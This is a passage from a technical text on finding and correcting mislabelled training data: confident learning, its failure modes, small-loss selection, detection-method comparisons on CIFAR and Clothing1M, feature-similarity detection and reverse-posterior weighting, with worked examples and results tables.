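4. Tabulate the counts by given label and counted class, scale each row up to the number of examples with that label, and divide by the size of the dataset. The result estimates how often each given label occurs with each true class.
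5. Remove the suspected errors and train a new network on the rest.

Suppose a dataset has ten photographs, six labelled "dog" and four labelled "cat". The network's average output for "dog" is 0.70 on the photographs labelled "dog", and its average output for "cat" is 0.50 on those labelled "cat". These averages are the thresholds for the two classes.

| Label | Output for "dog" | Output for "cat" | Counted as |
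|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.95 | 0.05 | dog |
| dog | 0.90 | 0.10 | dog |
| dog | 0.85 | 0.15 | dog |
| dog | 0.80 | 0.20 | dog |
| dog | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
| dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | cat |
| cat | 0.30 | 0.70 | cat |
| cat | 0.40 | 0.60 | cat |
| cat | 0.55 | 0.45 | – |
| cat | 0.75 | 0.25 | dog |

The method counts five of the six photographs labeled "dog", four as dogs and one as a cat. Scaling these counts up to all six gives 4.8 dogs and 1.2 cats. The same calculation for the four photographs labeled "cat" gives 2.67 cats and 1.33 dogs, so an estimated 2.53 of the ten labels are wrong. These estimates also give the flip rates for a transition matrix. Of the 6.13 dogs, 1.33 (22%) are labeled "cat", and of the 3.87 cats, 1.2 (31%) are labeled "dog". Ten photographs are far too few for these figures to be reliable, but the same calculation applies to larger datasets.

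The ninth photograph shows the effect of the thresholds. The network gives it an output of 0.55 for dog, slightly higher than its output for cat, so a rule that flags every disagreement would flag it. Confident learning does not flag it, because this network generally gives cats low outputs and 0.55 is not a high output for a dog.

Northcutt and colleagues try five rules for step 5. The simplest removes every example whose label differs from the network's most probable class, without using thresholds. The default removes the examples counted under another class, which here are the sixth and tenth. Pruning by class removes the estimated number of errors from each class, starting with the examples with the lowest self-confidence. Pruning by noise rate does this for each pair of classes, starting with the examples whose output for the suspected true class most exceeds their output for the label.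 The strictest rule removes only examples that both kinds of pruning select.

Removing mislabeled examples also shrinks the classes that are mislabeled most often. If annotators label 40% of cats as dogs, only 60% of the cats remain after a perfect clean-up, so each remaining cat gets a weight of 1/0.6 in the new network's loss.

The method was tested on CIFAR-10 with labels flipped at random, more often between some classes than others. When 20% of labels were wrong, a network trained on the cleaned data reached 91.1% accuracy, against 78.4% for a network trained on everything. When 40% were wrong, the figures were 86.7% and 60.2%. Removing every example whose label disagreed with the network's prediction, without thresholds, reached 89.6% and 83.9%, so the thresholds account for a small part of the gain. When 70% of labels were wrong, no version got above 42% accuracy.

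### When the counts are exact

Confident learning can find every error even if the probabilities are wrong. Northcutt and colleagues start with an ideal network, whose output for each input equals the row of the transition matrix T for its true class. Our annotators label 60% of cats as cats and 40% as dogs, so the ideal output for a cat is (0.6, 0.4, 0). The threshold for "cat" is then a weighted average of the entries in the "cat" column of T, and the largest entry in a column can't be below the average. If the largest entry is on the diagonal, every cat reaches the threshold for "cat". A cat may also reach another class's threshold, in which case the method picks the class with the highest output. That class is "cat" if the diagonal entry is also the largest in its row. If both conditions hold for every class, the method counts every example under its true class, whatever its label.

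In this ideal case the network's first choice is also always right. The thresholds become useful when the network is biased. Suppose there are only cats and dogs, in equal numbers, and the network's output for "cat" is half what it should be. It is 0.30 for a cat instead of 0.60, and 0.05 for a dog instead of 0.10. The network's first choice is then "dog" for every photograph. The thresholds change with the outputs, to 0.26 for "cat" and 0.87 for "dog". A cat's output of 0.30 for "cat" reaches the "cat" threshold, and its output of 0.70 for "dog" is below the "dog" threshold, so the method still counts every photograph correctly. Northcutt and colleagues prove that this works whenever the error scales or shifts all the outputs for a class in the same way and no example reaches two thresholds.

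They also allow errors that differ from one example to the next, as long as no output crosses its threshold. In their example, a dog wrongly labeled "fox" has ideal outputs of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.2 for "fox", and the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.6. The method finds the wrong label as long as the "dog" output is no more than 0.1 too low and the "fox" output is less than 0.4 too high. (The ideal outputs sum to 1.1, so they can't come from a softmax, but the condition is clear.) This condition is much weaker than requiring calibrated probabilities, but it has to hold for every example and every class, and nobody can check it without the true labels.

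All three results assume that the ideal output depends only on the true class. This rules out both overlapping classes and noise that varies with the input. Suppose scans indicate a 95% chance of disease for half the patients in a study and a 5% chance for the other half. The labels come from biopsies and are all correct. If a network has learned these probabilities perfectly, the threshold for each class is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The network gives every healthy patient with a worrying scan an output of 0.95 for "disease", so confident learning counts that patient as sick. It also counts sick patients with a reassuring scan as healthy. It therefore reports that 5% of the labels are wrong.

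### Correct labels on hard examples

The patients in that example illustrate a general problem. A low output for the label can mean that the label is wrong, that the input is unusual for its class, or that the network hasn't learned enough to recognise it. No score computed from the outputs can distinguish these cases.

When 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the default version of confident learning found 86% of the errors, but only 67% of the labels it flagged were wrong. With 50,000 training images, it would find about 8,600 of the 10,000 errors and also flag about 4,200 correct labels. On ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues checked a random sample of 500 flagged images by hand and found a wrong label, more than one object or a problem with the class definitions in 58% of them. On Amazon reviews, where the score came from a simple model that ignores most of the word order, the reviews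 ranked most likely to be mislabeled included sarcastic ones whose star ratings were right.

Flags on correct labels can still be useful when many of them involve the same pair of classes, because they can reveal a fault in the list of classes. The largest count of suspected errors on ImageNet was for 645 images labelled "projectile" that the method counted as "missile". It also counted 433 images labelled "missile" as "projectile". The two classes overlap, since a missile is a projectile. The method also found that the class "maillot", a kind of swimsuit, appears twice in the dataset by mistake. Relabelling individual images wouldn't repair either fault.

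Discarding hard examples along with mislabelled ones can lower accuracy. Dang and colleagues trained a small language model on search results in eight subject categories, some with random wrong labels, and removed the 20% of examples that each score ranked most suspicious. Accuracy on new text fell from 88.6% to 87.2% with the normalised margin, 86.1% with self-confidence and 83.0% with confidence-weighted entropy. The last result fits the table above, because that score picks out examples that confuse the network, many of which have correct labels. When the wrong labels instead followed a fixed pattern, with examples of one category relabelled as one other category, removing examples by self-confidence raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.4%.

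### Selection that keeps only the clean region

When label errors depend on the input, selecting examples with low loss can also produce an unrepresentative training set, even if every selected label is correct. Suppose 50 of 100 inputs are sharp photographs, with 10% of their labels wrong, and the other 50 are blurred, with half of their labels wrong. There are three classes, the input determines the true class, and the wrong labels are split evenly between the other two classes. An ideal network then outputs 0.90 for a correct label on a sharp photograph, 0.50 for a correct label on a blurred one, and 0.25 or less for any wrong label, so it ranks every correct label above every wrong one. If we keep the 50 examples with the lowest loss, all their labels are correct, but only 5 of them are blurred photographs, or 10% compared with half of the original data.

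Berthon and colleagues demonstrate this with the three concentric circles from the previous section, where labels are most often wrong at the top. At each epoch they trained a network only on the examples that had the smallest losses in the epoch before, gradually keeping fewer. With 40% of labels wrong overall, the half of the data with the smallest losses after ten epochs came mostly from the clean region at the bottom, and training neglected the noisy region at the top. The network therefore learns from a different distribution of inputs than the one it will later be used on. This mismatch is called covariate shift. The usual remedy is to give more weight to the under-represented inputs, but Berthon and colleagues point out that calculating these weights requires the clean posterior, which is unknown.

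In the photograph example, keeping all 70 correct labels instead of 50 would reduce the imbalance to 45 against 25. That requires knowing the overall noise rate, and it works only while the outputs are close to ideal. Some methods select a fixed share from each class, which guards against losing whole classes, but the blurred images within a class can still be lost.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that the structure of label noise matters as well as the amount. Islam and colleagues compared labels from weak classifiers on clear images with labels from strong classifiers on degraded images. When 11% or 19% of labels were wrong, Co-teaching, a small-loss method, beat plain training by 1 to 3 percentage points on the first kind of label and by 1 to 5 points on the second. At higher noise rates, small-loss selection could fail on the degraded images while still working on labels from weak classifiers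 at the same rates. Classifiers tend to give degraded images the same wrong label. They mistook many classes for frogs under strong pixel noise and for cats under blur. If most blurred dogs are labeled "cat", a network learns that blurred dogs are cats, and the correct labels then have high loss.

### Comparing detection methods

Pickler and colleagues ran one of the few broad comparisons of ways to find wrong labels. They let each method flag as many examples as there were wrong labels and measured the share of wrong labels it missed. Because the numbers of flagged and wrong labels are equal, this is also the share of flagged labels that are correct. If 20% of labels are wrong, flagging at random would miss 80% of the wrong ones.

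The methods differ mainly in the score they use and in when they measure it. The scores include self-confidence and the logit margin, which is the largest logit for any other class minus the logit for the label. The logit margin depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, whereas the normalised margin depends on their difference. Some methods use the outputs at the last epoch, while others average the probabilities over all epochs. The CIFAR-10N labels were made by choosing a wrong answer from crowd workers whenever one was available, and Food-101N has photographs of food with labels from the web. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels missed.

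| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 20% pair | CIFAR-100, 20% pair | CIFAR-10N, 40% | Clothing1M, 38% | Food-101N, 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence, last epoch | 9 | 13 | 49 | 16 | 32 | 44 |
| Logit margin, last epoch | 9 | 12 | 30 | 15 | 31 | 46 |
| Self-confidence, averaged | 8 | 8 | 41 | 15 | 32 | 33 |
| Logit margin, averaged | 7 | 6 | 18 | 13 | 28 | 35 |
| Confident learning, default | 24 | 23 | 45 | 28 | 42 | 66 |
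| Confident learning, prune by class | 9 | 33 | 63 | 17 | 38 | 45 |

The logit margin of the averaged probabilities was the most reliable choice, though not the best in every column. Averaging helps because the network may give a wrong label a low probability for most of training, even if it has partly memorised that label by the end.

The margin's advantage is greatest with pair noise, and the formula for label confidence explains why. If a label k can arise only from class k itself or from one other class j, then with 20% flips

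r = 0.8 η_k / (0.8 η_k + 0.2 η_j),

which depends only on the ratio of η_j to η_k. The logit margin measures that ratio whenever j is the strongest rival. Self-confidence also falls when probability goes to classes that could never have produced the label, which makes hard but correctly labelled images look suspicious. With symmetric noise any class can produce the label, and the two scores performed about equally on CIFAR-10.

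Confident learning did badly here, but the comparison is partly unfair to it because the method itself sets how many labels to flag. Pickler and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at the number of labels that the default version flagged. Confident learning still missed more errors than the averaged logit margin did. The gap was wide on CIFAR-100 with pair noise (40% against 12%) and on Food-101N (68% against 40%), but small on Clothing1M (52% against 50%).

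On seven tabular datasets with 20% symmetric noise, the share of wrong labels that the averaged logit margin missed ranged from 0.2% on mushroom descriptions to 31% on fetal heart recordings. A method that groups examples by how their loss changes during training missed 21% on the heart recordings but was much less consistent on images. Tuning the methods on examples with known errors, up to a tenth of the training data, barely changed their ranking.

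Detection can also fail when too many of a class's labels are wrong. In the part of Clothing1M that has both original and corrected labels, one class has 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most methods did no better than chance on it. Every method in the table relies on the network having learned something close to the true class from its label, but most images with this label show something else.

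### Similarity between examples

Another approach uses the network's features, the numbers that the last layer before the logits computes for each input, instead of its output probabilities. Dang and colleagues found that wrongly labelled examples usually have features more similar to those of their true class than to those of other classes. For each training example, their method finds the examples with the most similar features in a reference set of 1,000 and calculates the fraction that have the same label. A low fraction suggests that the label is wrong, and if a large majority of these neighbours share another label, the method can use that one instead.

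They compared this method with the three confidence scores on the search results and the film reviews, after changing labels in one of three ways: at random, from each class to one particular other class, or in dense clusters of examples, as an attacker might. The confidence scores detected the first two types of wrong label well but the third poorly. If nearly all the examples in a cluster have the same wrong label, the noisy posterior itself favours that label, and cross-fitting can't correct this.

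The table gives test accuracy on the search results, in per cent, after removing the 20% of examples each method ranked most suspicious.

| Method | Random | One class to another | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 88.6 | 82.5 | 79.4 |
| Self-confidence | 86.1 | 87.4 | 78.0 |
| Feature similarity (cosine) | 89.4 | 85.0 | 81.5 |

Similarity did better with clusters, and relabelling the suspicious examples instead of removing them raised accuracy to 83.4%. On the film reviews, the methods were within about a percentage point of each other. The 1,000 reference examples came from the validation data, whose labels the team did not corrupt. Judging labels by confidence scores involved no such examples, so similarity's advantage may come from the clean reference labels as much as from the features.

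The features must also suit the task. With features from a general-purpose language model that had eight billion parameters and had not been trained on the categories, the method detected 71% of random errors in the search results at 20% noise, compared with 93% using features from the small model trained on the noisy labels. On the film reviews, the figures were 42% and 79%. So a network that has never seen the noisy labels, and can't have memorised them, may still provide worse features for detecting errors.

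### Weighting by the reverse posterior

Scores based on the network's output alone leave out how likely each class is to produce the given label. The reverse posterior, the probability of each true class given both the input and the label, accounts for this. In September 2026 Zhang and colleagues used it to set how strongly forward correction acts on each doubtful label.

Selective posterior margin regularisation keeps the forward-corrected loss and adds a term only when the class with the highest reverse posterior differs from the label. This term pushes that class's logit up until it exceeds every other logit by a fixed amount. Its weight is the gap between the two highest entries of the reverse posterior, so the term has almost no effect when they are nearly tied.

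In the earlier example, a photograph was labelled "dog", the network's first choice was fox, and the reverse posterior was 0.52 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.28 for fox. The method pushes the cat logit above the fox logit with a weight of 0.52 − 0.28 = 0.24, without replacing the label with "cat". If the reverse posterior had been 0.41 for cat and 0.39 for fox, the weight would have been only 0.02.

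Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network for 200 epochs with the exact T. They compared the result with ordinary forward correction and with forward correction combined with Mixup and early stopping. Each figure is test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric |
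|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward correction | 89.1 | 68.4 | 87.5 | 54.7 | 24.9 |
| With Mixup and early stopping | 90.9 | 73.7 | 88.8 | 57.1 | 29.3 |
| Reverse-posterior weighting | 91.6 | 75.4 | 90.2 | 59.0 | 31.8 |

The gain over ordinary forward correction was 2.5 to 7.0 percentage points. It was largest at 80% noise, where ordinary forward correction deteriorated most late in training, and that deterioration accounts for much of the gain. Over the version with Mixup and early stopping, the gain was 0.7 to 2.5 points.

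A more informative test changed only the extra term's weight, keeping the same examples and pushed classes. On CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, accuracy was 72.6% with a fixed weight, 74.1% when the weight was the gap between the network's two highest output probabilities, and 75.4% when it was the gap in the reverse posterior. The reverse-posterior gap was better in all five runs. It was also better at telling right targets from wrong ones. When an example whose pushed class was the true one was compared with an example whose pushed class wasn't, the first had the larger weight 84% of the time with the reverse posterior and 77% with the output probabilities.

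At this noise rate, the reverse posterior multiplies the label's probability by 2.25 and rescales. Suppose the network outputs 0.50 for "truck", 0.20 for the label "frog", and a total of 0.30 for the other eight classes. The outputs for "truck" and "frog" differ by 0.30, but the reverse posterior is 0.40 for "truck" and 0.36 for "frog", a difference of only 0.04. Ordinary prediction confidence therefore makes the label look more clearly wrong than it is.

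Asymmetric noise can also change which class the method pushes. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, the class chosen by the reverse posterior differed from the network's first choice for about 3,180 training images. The reverse posterior was right for 75% of these images and the first choice for 61%. Using the reverse posterior to choose the class raised accuracy from 88.9% to 90.2%.

These results depend on how accurate T is. With the *Dual T* estimate, at 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the method still improved on forward correction, from 66.7% to 71.6%. But the share of its extra training signal that pushed towards a wrong class rose from 3.2% with the exact T to 5.1% with *Dual T* and 6.8% with anchor points. On the crowd labels of CIFAR-100, where T is only an approximation because the errors depend on the image, the gain was 1.4 points.
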